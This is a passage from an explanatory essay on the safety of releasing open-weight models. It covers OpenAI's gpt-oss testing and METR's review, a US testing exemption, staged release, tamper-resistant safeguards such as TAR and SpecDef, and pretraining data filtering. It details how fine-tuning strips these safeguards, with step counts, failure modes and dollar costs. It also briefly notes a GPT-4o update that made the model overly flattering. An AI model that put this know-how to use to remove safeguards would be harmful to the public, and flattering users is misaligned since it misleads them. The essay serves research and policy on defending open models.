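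METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process", and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, which it did not share. Outsiders can therefore examine the scores but can't check how OpenAI used them to reach its verdict. A threshold that only the developer knows is also easier to move when a launch is near. There is no evidence that OpenAI moved one, but outsiders couldn't rule it out.

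The review had other limits. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, could only propose changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and did not assess whether the release was a good idea. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR counts eight. Some of the outside advice clearly improved the test. For example, OpenAI added training on finding errors in laboratory procedures, the skill in which the model was furthest behind the experts.

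METR also describes a danger that OpenAI's imagined attacker doesn't cover. A biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for its own legitimate work and publish the result, and someone else could then modify it to cause harm. The attacker would need far less than a seven-figure budget because the start-up would already have paid for the expensive retraining. This is plausible, since several companies retrained R1 within months and some published the results.

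### How the answer ages

The weights of gpt-oss-120b have not changed since release, but the means of modifying them keep improving. Computing gets cheaper, developers write better software for running agents, and new specialised datasets appear. Someone who repeated OpenAI's experiment a few years later would probably produce a more dangerous model. But newer open models would probably be better starting points by then, so the old one would add less to what attackers could already do.

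OpenAI's comparison with other open models changed while the researchers were working on it. At first they mainly compared gpt-oss with the updated R1, and SecureBio found that the altered copy of gpt-oss was generally better. Then Alibaba and Moonshot released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were about as good as the altered gpt-oss on the biology tests. OpenAI could say that its model would not significantly advance the state of the art only after it added these two models. The same scores would have looked like a bigger advance a few weeks earlier.

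The comparison was also uneven because the researchers did not give the rival models the same harmful training. Those models might have scored higher with it, so OpenAI may well have overstated how much gpt-oss added. The rival models, which people had already downloaded, could also have been more dangerous than their scores indicated.

Judging each release only by what it adds can also let danger build up in small steps. Suppose the best open model scores 40% on an exam where 54% would be alarming, and each new release scores 2 points higher than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model makes little difference, yet the seventh release reaches 54%. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and want developers to consider the absolute level of danger as well.

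Casper and colleagues cite a lag of 6 to 12 months between closed models and open ones. OpenAI first treated a model as having High capability in biology in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT Agent, a hosted system that carries out tasks on the web. If the lag also holds for biology, open models would have caught up with ChatGPT Agent between January and July 2026. In cybersecurity, Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its model Mythos was adept at finding vulnerabilities, and strictly limited its release. With the same lag, open models would reach a similar ability between October 2026 and April 2027.

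These dates are rough, because the lag may differ between fields and an open model trained for a particular harmful purpose could reach a given capability before the published version does. But open models have clearly improved at hacking since gpt-oss failed every simulated network attack. GLM-5.3, for example, produced browser exploits in Anthropic's tests. The two models were tested differently, so these results don't show how much better GLM-5.3 is, but they do show why a result from August 2025 is a poor guide to the open models of late 2026.

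### Why a release needs more testing than an update

Because OpenAI held GPT-4o's weights, it could withdraw the April 2025 update that had made the model too flattering. Users did not have to install anything and could not have kept the faulty version. The withdrawal stopped the update from causing further harm, though it couldn't undo any harm already done.

OpenAI says in the gpt-oss model card that after release it can't add further protections against a determined attacker or revoke access.

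The permanence of released weights benefits honest users. A hospital that has checked gpt-oss-120b for its own use can run exactly that model for ten years, while a hospital that relies on a hosted model may find that its provider has changed or retired it. But permanence also means the developer has to catch any dangerous fault before release. A company can reasonably update a hosted model after moderate testing because it can reverse the update, but it should test for longer and demand a wider margin of safety before publishing weights.

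### The American government's exemption

Governments could run such tests themselves, or at least check the developers' work. In August 2026 the US administration decided not to put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, which it had designed for models with sophisticated hacking abilities. Officials told AI developers this at a White House meeting on 4 August, according to two unnamed sources cited in *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

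The exemption also covers Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The White House had not published the testing framework at the time and was considering keeping it private, so the public could not see its exact terms or reasoning. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He also argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. That objection applies to binding rules and has little force against a voluntary programme.

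A better argument for the exemption is that the government can test an open model without the developer's cooperation. Its experts can download Kimi K3 like anyone else, retrain it and see what it can do. They could then warn hospitals or software companies about what to expect. But they could start only after publication, when a bad result can no longer prevent the release. A late test of a hosted model is still very useful because the provider can act on the result. The exemption therefore leaves out the models for which testing in advance matters most.

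Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators urged Trump to work with Congress to make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. They also worried that opaque, case-by-case restrictions on American systems would drive customers to Chinese ones, which appear cheaper and easier to get. A requirement that applied only to American developers could have the same effect.

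Developers are free to test their own open models as OpenAI did, but they have weak incentives to do so. The test costs money and takes skilled people away from other work, and a bad result may force the company to cancel a product it has already paid to train. A company that skips the test has no bad result to explain. Even a light requirement to test and publish the outcome would reduce this advantage, without the government having to decide which models may be released.

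### Widening access in stages

A developer can also release a model in stages and learn from the smaller versions before releasing the largest. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. In the meantime, it could watch for misuse of the smaller versions. GPT-2 was weak by current standards, but the same approach would suit a model whose dangers are harder to predict.

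For a model like gpt-oss, the developer might first let several outside teams try to make it dangerous on secure machines. The teams would have months to do this, instead of 14 days to suggest improvements, and would bring data and ideas that the developer's own staff lack. The developer could then offer the model as a hosted service that customers can fine-tune, and see what they try to train it to do. If something went wrong in either stage, the developer could still withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. It would publish the weights only if both stages went well.

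Staged release has limits, because a careful attacker won't train a model for a crime on a service that keeps records and will wait for the download instead. Months of hosted use without incident are therefore weak evidence of what people will do in private. Tests by outside teams are more informative because the teams are trying to cause failures, but they can only find what is possible with the tools available at the time.

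Delay also disadvantages people who need a model they can run themselves. OpenAI suggests that open models could be especially valuable for health care in places where privacy and cost are obstacles, and reports that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on a test of health conversations. If an equally capable open model is already available, making those users wait protects hardly anyone. Staged release is most justified for a model that, after modification, would be clearly more dangerous than anything people can already download. Comparisons like OpenAI's can help identify such a model if the developer gives its rivals' models the same harmful training.

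The developer should also decide beforehand which results would stop the release. METR would ideally like companies to publish fixed thresholds. As a compromise, it proposes that they update the thresholds regularly and share the changes with the public or outside reviewers before any tests begin. Otherwise, a company could go through every stage and then find a reason to release the model regardless of the results.

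Even well-run testing would only help a developer decide whether to release a model. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace. They think safe releases will then probably require new techniques, including ways to keep users from training a model for certain tasks.

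## Training a model so that its safeguards survive modification

The best-known attempt to publish a model with a restriction that survives further training is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They tried to lock one part of the behaviour of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, while leaving people free to adapt the rest.

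The main version of TAR restricts knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The model should have little of this knowledge when the developer publishes it, and still have little after an outsider trains it on texts about these subjects. Another version is meant to preserve the model's refusals of harmful requests.

### What a tamper-resistant safeguard has to do

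Tamirisa and colleagues score a model on safety and on capability. If θ stands for the published weights, safeguard included, and attack(θ) for the weights after somebody has tampered with them, the developer wants two things:

- capability(θ) is high;
- safety(attack(θ)) is high for a broad range of strong attacks.

The first condition rules out defenses that make the model useless, such as overwriting its weights with random numbers, which would prevent attackers from ever getting dangerous advice out of it.

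The second condition depends on which attacks count. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to the weights but only enough computing power for about 500 steps of fine-tuning. They exclude anyone willing to spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since that person could train a model without safeguards. They also exclude attempts to trick the model with clever wording. Calling a safeguard tamper-resistant therefore means little unless the attacks are specified.

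The paper measures dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge close to the dangerous material rather than asking for weapon recipes, on the theory that a model without this knowledge will also lack the dangerous material. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, and a good safeguard keeps the score there. To measure general capability, the paper uses MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, leaving out those related to the restricted subject.

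### Training against simulated attacks

The researchers first give the model a safeguard that doesn't yet have to resist tampering. For weapons knowledge, they train the model so that dangerous text produces internal activity resembling random noise, while harmless text still leads to normal predictions.

The training program then simulates an attack. It copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on dangerous text for 64 steps, testing it at intervals on a separate batch of dangerous text.

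Next, the program works out how to adjust the original weights so that the same attack would have failed. An exact answer would require tracing the effect of each original weight through all 64 steps, which is impractical for 8 billion weights. Instead, the program calculates the correction that would spoil the attacked copy and applies it to the original, as if the attack had only shifted the weights by a fixed amount. It then discards the copy and repeats the process with a new attack. The researchers ran 750 rounds for weapons knowledge.

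The results depended heavily on what the training tried to disrupt. Earlier work on smaller models had tried to maximize the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error shot up in the first few steps of the attack and then fell, so the attacker was only briefly delayed. TAR instead aims for high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its guesses evenly over all possible next words. With this approach, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any point in the 64 steps.

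A model trained only to frustrate attackers would soon be useless, so every round also includes some harmless text. The program penalises the model for predicting that text badly and for letting its internal activity on it drift. In slightly simplified notation, the whole objective is:

minimise over θ:  λ₁ · E[ T(attack(θ); H) ] + λ₂ · R(θ; B)

The symbols mean the following:

- θ is the set of weights that the developer is adjusting, and attack(θ) is what a simulated attack turns them into.
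- H is the collection of dangerous texts and B the collection of harmless ones.
- T is the tamper-resistance error, which is low when the attacked model's guesses about H are evenly spread.
- E is the average over the simulated attacks.
- R is the retention error, which is low when the model still handles B as it did before.
- λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed numbers that set how much each error counts.

The retention error has two parts:

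R(θ; B) = E[ P(θ, x) + ‖h(θ, x) − h(θ₀, x)‖² ]

Here E is the average over harmless passages x from B, and P is the model's ordinary error in predicting the next word of x. h is the model's internal activity as it reads x, and θ₀ is the model's weights just after the initial safeguard was added. The squared double bars measure how far apart the two patterns of activity are.

For biosecurity and cybersecurity, the researchers set λ₁ to 4 and λ₂ to 1. Suppose an adjustment lowers the tamper-resistance error by 0.5 but raises the retention error by 1. The total changes by 4 × (−0.5) + 1 × 1 = −1, so the program accepts the adjustment even though the model gets worse at ordinary work. A developer can choose other weights, but still has to give up some ordinary performance for more tamper resistance, or the reverse.

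### The original results

Tamirisa and colleagues then ran 26 attacks on the finished models for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. Many differed from the attacks used in training. The table compares TAR with the unprotected model and with RMU, an earlier method that suppresses dangerous knowledge but doesn't train against tampering. Figures are percentages of questions answered correctly, and those after tampering are averages over all the attacks.

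| Subject | Dangerous knowledge, unprotected | RMU after tampering | TAR before tampering | TAR after tampering | Ordinary knowledge, unprotected | Ordinary knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

Tampering undid nearly all of RMU's effect but, on average, little of TAR's. No earlier method had come close to TAR's resistance. But TAR also lowered the model's score on ordinary knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which affects every user whether or not anyone attacks the model.

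The averages also overstate TAR's protection, because an attacker can try several approaches and keep the best result. In biosecurity, most attacks left the score near 25%, but six of the 26 pushed it above 50%, and the most successful reached 68%, almost as high as the unprotected model's score. The 68% is therefore a better measure of the protection than the 35% average.

The version that protects refusals did less well. After tampering, it complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Its conversation score was 6.3 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

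An open model should remain useful to people who want to adapt it. When the researchers fine-tuned the biosecurity version on economics texts, its score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on dangerous biology rose by only two points. However, they warn that when TAR withstands an attack, the attacked model also loses much of its general ability. They accept this when the user is an attacker, but an honest user whose training data happens to contain some of the restricted material could ruin the model without knowing why. A vaccine company would face a much higher risk of this than a bakery training the model on cake orders.

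The researchers could repair particular weaknesses once they knew about them, but only before the model was released. One type of attack had broken an earlier version's safeguards, leaving it with a biosecurity score of 58.7%. After they added a short form of that attack to the training, the score fell to 29.7%.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

When Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) first posted the paper, under the same title, they claimed in the abstract that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". In the text, they reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. They reduced the claim to "hundreds" of steps in the abstract of the published 2025 version.

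The change followed checks by a group from Princeton University and Google, reported in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The group used the TAR team's own software to rerun three of the original attacks on the biosecurity model that team had released. They repeated each attack five times, varying only the random order of the training examples. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had recovered a score of about 45%. In the reruns, each attack recovered a score above 60% at least once.

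Tamirisa and colleagues investigated this and found a fault in some standard software they had used. It had ignored their settings and given the test attacks examples in orders that the model had already seen during training. Their published paper explains the fault and reports that, once it was corrected, the protection was consistent for 500 steps but varied from run to run at 1,000, the length that Qi and colleagues tested.

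Qi and colleagues also found problems that the length of the attack doesn't explain. Attacks succeeded more reliably after small changes to their settings or a switch to more widely used training software. When the researchers changed the format of the dangerous biology questions, the first released version of TAR scored above 45% without any tampering. The TAR team traced this to dangerous material in the supposedly harmless training texts and retrained the model. The new version no longer had that weakness, but it had become oversensitive to innocent biology questions. It also answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused.

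The most damaging finding is that the protected model regained much of its score on the dangerous questions when Qi and colleagues trained it further on the harmless texts from TAR's own training. Those texts shouldn't teach anyone about biological weapons, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights and TAR had only made it hard to reach. The economics test shows that not every innocent use has this effect, but a developer still can't assume that only people with bad intentions will undo the safeguard.

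They also found that RepNoise, another safeguard meant to survive fine-tuning, lost much of its effect after training on just 100 harmless examples. The two methods work differently, so the weakness is probably not unique to TAR.

### TamperBench

Qi and colleagues examined only two safeguards, and teams that propose new ones tend to choose their own attacks and measures. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built *TAMPERBENCH* to test models and safeguards in the same way. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models were versions of Llama with added defences, including TAR. Two of the nine kinds of tampering imitated a well-meaning developer fine-tuning a model for ordinary work. Six trained the model on harmful material in various ways, and one interfered with the model's internal activity as it ran.

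For each combination of model and tampering, the researchers tried 40 different settings and kept the most harmful result. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They measured usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and discarded any result in which the model had lost more than 10% of its previous score.

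This cap prevents misleading successes, in which a tampered model agrees to help with a crime but is no longer capable enough to be much help. When the researchers removed the cap, tampering lowered the MMLU-Pro score of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 59% to 18%.

Even with the cap, all 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. One of the Mistral models already scored 0.64 before tampering, so tampering did not account for all of the harm. But the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all reached between 0.86 and 0.90, regardless of their starting scores. Larger models did no better in preliminary tests, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93.

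TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama model, more than most of the other defences did. But it also lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro from about 45% to about 18% before any tampering. About 8 points of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Protecting one model also achieves little while people can get an equally good model without the protection. A criminal who found the protected model too hard to modify could download the original Llama, which is more capable and easier to corrupt.

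The researchers also applied seven defences themselves, including TAR, to three models. No defence withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities. TAR reduced the average harm score after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

*TAMPERBENCH* leaves some questions about TAR open because it measures whether a model will answer harmful requests, whereas TAR's best results concern the knowledge a model contains. *TamperTest*, a framework that tracks a model throughout an attack instead of comparing only its start and end, also found failures in existing defences. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three models and found that defences against harmful fine-tuning can also fail under changes that need no training.

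According to Casper and colleagues, developers of such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best result the researchers know of from outside testers is resistance to several hundred training steps. This gap can arise without dishonesty, because a team naturally tests its defence against the attacks it has thought of and fixes the weaknesses they reveal.

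### Why slowing down training is not enough

Most of this work proceeded by trial and error. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to develop a theory for it in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. Domenic Rosati led both this research and the earlier work on RepNoise.

They treat a defence as a way to increase the number of steps an attacker needs. Fine-tuning resembles walking downhill in fog towards a low point, where the height of the ground is the model's error on the attacker's task. The walker can feel the slope underfoot but can't see far ahead. On gently curving ground, long strides are safe. On sharply curving ground, a long stride may land on the opposite slope, so the walker has to take tiny ones. For the fastest standard method that uses only the slope, and for a landscape shaped like a simple bowl, the number of steps is:

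k ≥ √(2L · d² / ε) − 1

Here k is the number of steps that guarantees the result, and L measures how sharply the loss surface can curve. d is the distance between the published weights and the ones the attacker wants, and ε is how far above the lowest possible loss the attacker is willing to end up. If 2L · d² / ε equals 10,000, the attacker needs 99 steps. If the developer makes the curvature four times as sharp, the number under the root becomes 40,000 and the attacker needs 199 steps. Real models have less regular loss surfaces, but curvature limits the speed of training there too.

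The formula also shows where a developer could intervene. Increasing the distance d has not worked well, because a model that has read much of the internet is already close to being good at most tasks. Another idea is to place the published weights in a local minimum that the attacker's training can't escape, but such minima are rare in large models and extremely hard to find, so the remaining option is to change the curvature.

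Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, increases the curvature directly. It enlarges certain components of the weights and adds layers that cancel the change, so the model gives the same answers but becomes very slow to train. TAR needs hundreds of rounds of simulated attacks, whereas SpecDef processed ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, in under 15 seconds. SpecDef also avoids the loss of ordinary knowledge that TAR causes.

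The researchers then proved that SpecDef can't stop a determined attacker. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. Anyone who understands such a defence can restore fast training, using resources that grow only in proportion to the size of the model. Making the curvature sharper therefore won't help, though the proof doesn't show that every possible defence must fail. The researchers conclude that future work has to look for something other than control over the speed of training.

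As a safeguard against dangerous uses, SpecDef has the further drawback that it slows all training, whatever the subject. A bakery fine-tuning the model on its e-mails would face the same obstacle as an attacker, and would probably know less about how to get around it. A developer who wants to keep the model open to adaptation needs a safeguard that impedes only harmful training, as TAR is at least intended to do.

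### What several hundred steps cost

A step sounds like a unit of effort, but it takes very little of an attacker's time. The cost depends on how much text each step processes. Suppose each step uses 64 passages of 500 tokens, or 32,000 tokens in all. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one step on a model with 8 billion parameters takes:

6 × 8 billion × 32,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations

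A data-centre processor might perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice, so the step would take roughly 13 seconds and, at $3 an hour, cost about one cent. The table gives the corresponding figures for attacks of different lengths on eight rented processors.

| Steps | Where the number comes from | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | The attacks in TAR's final tests | 13 minutes | $5 |
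| 5,000 | The longest attack in TAR's first version | 2.2 hours | $53 |
| 50,000 | Ten times the first version's longest attack | 22 hours | $533 |

These are rough figures for computing alone, and a clumsy attacker could easily spend several times as much. They are consistent with Casper and colleagues' estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker also has to pay for failed attempts. Forty attempts, the number *TAMPERBENCH* made for each kind of tampering, would cost about $213 at 500 steps each.

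TAR may not last even 500 steps. Rosati and colleagues tested it on a slightly newer Llama model with five attack settings. In one, the model scored only 31% on dangerous biology after 510 steps. In the other four, it passed 60% after between 66 and 126 steps. RMU, which isn't designed to resist tampering, lasted between 23 and 40 steps in the same four settings. So TAR made those attacks two to three times as long. At a cent a step, this might add only about 60 cents to the cost of an attack.

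Larger models cost more per step, but the total is still low. DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, would need about $25 worth of computing for 500 steps at the same efficiency. The harder part would be getting enough processors to work together, and that obstacle exists even without a safeguard.

OpenAI assumed that an attacker on gpt-oss could spend a seven-figure sum. A million dollars would pay for more than 90 million training steps on an 8-billion-parameter model. No defence has survived an attack near that size in an outside test, and one that did would probably make the model impossible for anyone to train.

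An attacker needs suitable training texts as well as computing power, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of a barrier it is to collect them. The difficulty surely varies with the purpose. Examples of a model complying with rude or illegal requests are easy to find or write, but reliable laboratory details about a dangerous pathogen are scarce, and a person who already has them needs the model less. For the hardest kinds of misuse, the shortage of good data may protect the public better than the safeguard does.

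The developer needs much more computation than the attacker. TAR runs 750 rounds of 64 simulated attack steps, or 48,000 steps in total, to withstand a few hundred from a real attacker. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight processors with 80 gigabytes of memory for an 8-billion-parameter model, and they list the computation needed to scale up as one of the method's limitations.

### The case for raising the cost anyway

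Tamirisa and colleagues, who defend this research, write that tamper resistance makes attacks take more effort at first but that attackers can eventually get around it, and they see it as one measure among others. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the defences they broke may still make an attack take more effort in some cases.

They suggest that developers state how much attack their safeguards can withstand, as safe makers do. A safe with a TL-15 rating withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Buyers understand that the safe can be broken into, and can decide whether 15 minutes is enough. A developer could state that a safeguard holds for 300 steps of a particular kind of fine-tuning, and let outsiders check the claim.

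The same resistance is worth less in a model than in a safe. A safe that takes fifteen minutes to open is useful to a jeweller because an alarm may bring the police in ten, but nobody is coming to stop an attacker who is retraining a downloaded model at home. Opening one safe also doesn't open the others, whereas an attacker who strips the safeguards from a model can upload the result for everyone. Only one person then has to do the extra work, and that person may well be a hobbyist who enjoys the challenge.

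The case for TAR-like defences is much stronger when nobody is attacking the model. Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where the aim is to prevent accidental misuse, from security, where somebody wants to remove the safeguard. People who weaken a model's refusals by accident have no reason to try 40 different settings until the protection fails. A safeguard that lasts a few hundred fine-tuning steps might cover much of the fine-tuning a small business does.

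*TAMPERBENCH* gives some support to this. Hossain and colleagues also tested a weak form of tampering, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data, which is closer to carelessness than to an attack. They adjusted two defences to suit these conditions. Booster cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07, and a variant of TAR cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full-strength attack, every one of these defended models scored at least 0.82, so a defence that helps a careless user can still do little to stop a determined one.

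Tamirisa and colleagues also point out that American developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a developer whose model is very easy to turn to critical harm might breach it. If a defence is inexpensive and does little damage to the model, a developer would struggle to justify leaving it out in court. TAR in its present form isn't such a defence, because honest users would lose so much of the model's ability. A company that adopted it mainly to protect itself from lawsuits could also give the public a false sense of security, which is what Qi and colleagues worry about most.

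For now, it seems reasonable for developers to use such defences against accidents when they don't degrade the model, but to make release decisions as if the defences weren't there. A developer that would consider a model too dangerous to publish unprotected shouldn't publish it just because TAR adds a few hundred steps to an attack.

Casper and colleagues suggest that defensive training might work better if it covered a wider variety of attacks, ran for much longer, or started while the model was still learning its basic knowledge. They acknowledge that there may be a fundamental limit to how thoroughly later training can suppress what a model has already learned. For some subjects, they consider filtering dangerous texts out of the original training data a more durable safeguard.

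## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model before release

A developer who expects outsiders to strip a model's safeguards can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model during training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on biological threats. They removed text related to the subject from the training data, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, and then tried to train the missing knowledge back in. The team came from the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

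### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Suppose a bakery has a secret recipe for rye bread. If the recipe was in the training data, the developer can train the model to refuse to reveal it, but the recipe stays in the weights. Refusal is a single general behavior that covers many requests, so a little further training can remove it, even if none of the new examples mention bread.

If a model's training data never included a recipe for something dangerous, someone who removes the model's refusals will get an answer, but the recipe will be wrong. To make the model answer correctly, they would have to find the recipe and train the model on it.

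Dangerous biology consists of many facts, and learning one doesn't teach a model the others. But a model trained on a wide range of ordinary biology already has the vocabulary and most of the concepts, so it may learn the missing facts quickly, though only experiments can show how quickly.

### The filter and what it cost

The models learned from about 410 million English web documents, or 500 billion tokens, and then from a final 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and worked questions. O'Brien and colleagues filtered both sets in up to two stages.

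The researchers began with a keyword list. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on threat-related biology, then dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data. They made up about 92% of the web documents and 91% of those in the final phase. This stage is an ordinary text search and needs almost no computing power.

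A classifier, a small language model, could then review the flagged documents. The researchers had trained it on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate how likely a text was to contain threat-related knowledge. A flagged document went back into the training data only if that estimate was below about 1%.

The strong version of the filter removed every flagged document without using the classifier, cutting 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the final phase. The weak version did the same with the web documents but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so other text replaced the documents that were filtered out.

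Using both stages on all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, including the work of making the list and training the classifier. Training one model took 3.14 × 10²²:

2.62 × 10²⁰ / 3.14 × 10²² ≈ 0.83%

The filter is cheap to run, but Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run and have to start again. Training one of these models took about 15,600 processor-hours, or $47,000 at $3 an hour, and retraining a model like gpt-oss-120b would cost millions of dollars.

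The keyword list also removed a lot of harmless text. In a test that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the threat-related documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. Its terms included "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which also appear in many harmless articles.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice exam that the TAR researchers used. They found that its answers were easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, and three other models all got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right without seeing the question. O'Brien's team removed those 405.

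The researchers also ran a harder version in which they gave the model only the question and checked which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on either version. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Its last column averages MMLU, the general exam, with three tests of common sense and reading.

| Training data | Threat-related, options visible | Threat-related, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
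|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models scored at or near chance when the answer options were hidden, but still scored 9 or 10 points above chance when the options were visible. They may have kept some relevant knowledge or found clues in the wording that the researchers had failed to remove.

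General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average is probably not a real benefit of filtering, because it comes mostly from one reading test, on which scores also rose by 8 to 10 points after a little practice with exam questions.

### Ten thousand steps of further training

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a defence that trains a finished model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activity, while its activity on harmless text stays the same. They left out TAR because it took a lot of compute and was delicate to run. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering.

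The researchers report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much further training on threat-related papers as models with defences added afterwards. The longest attacks ran for 10,000 steps and used 305 million tokens of these papers.

They also trained the models on harmless Wikipedia articles. This quickly undid circuit breaking, much as harmless text had undone TAR, but the filtered models' scores on threat-related questions didn't change. A bakery that fine-tunes a filtered model on its e-mails therefore can't restore dangerous biology knowledge by accident. This is an advantage over the defences in the previous section, however determined an attacker is.

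The result is weaker against an attacker than it sounds. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous* (2025) says the method "proved resilient even under sustained adversarial attack". But in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat 10,000 steps as the amount of training that restores the lost performance, and estimate that it would cost less than $100. Several of them work at the UK institute that helped run the original experiment.

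O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing costs little, but think good training texts may be the real obstacle. They note that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their exam and its accompanying collection of papers. That figure probably overstates the obstacle in this experiment, because an attacker doesn't need the exam and the papers came from a public medical database. Truly hazardous material might be harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much harder.

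*Bergson* (2026) presents software for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data. Its developers trained the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, mostly threat-related papers, and estimated how much each token had helped. When they retrained without the most helpful 10%, the model's error on the exam rose 21 times as much as when they left out a random 10%. If dangerous knowledge is this concentrated, developers may be able to remove much less text than O'Brien and colleagues did.

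O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, in the hope that a misinformed model would be even harder to correct than an ignorant one. This failed, and the false documents often raised the model's scores on dangerous questions, perhaps because they taught it the vocabulary and made the right answer easier to guess.

### What a search engine puts back

A filtered model can still understand threat-related text in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that another AI model wrote from the abstracts of threat-related papers. A non-expert would find the questions hard without the abstract but easy with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one.

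Circuit breaking helped here because it interfered with the model's processing of such text, even when the text contained the answer. A model with both defences lacked the dangerous knowledge and was also bad at using text supplied to it. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, every defence failed, including the combination.

This matters more now than it did in 2025, because people increasingly use models as agents that search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, since a person who can find a document through a search tool could read it without the model. That is convincing when the answer is in one abstract, but less so when the work consists of finding forty papers, noticing that two of them contradict each other and explaining the rest to a beginner. A capable model could help a good deal with that, even if none of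 the papers were in its training data. The missing knowledge might still slow it down, because it would be worse at choosing what to search for, but the experiment didn't test this.

### gpt-oss and Anthropic's filter

OpenAI also filtered the training data of gpt-oss. The model card, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), says the company removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". But according to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's own researchers found the filtering ineffective. The copy they trained to be dangerous still beat the experts on written biology questions.

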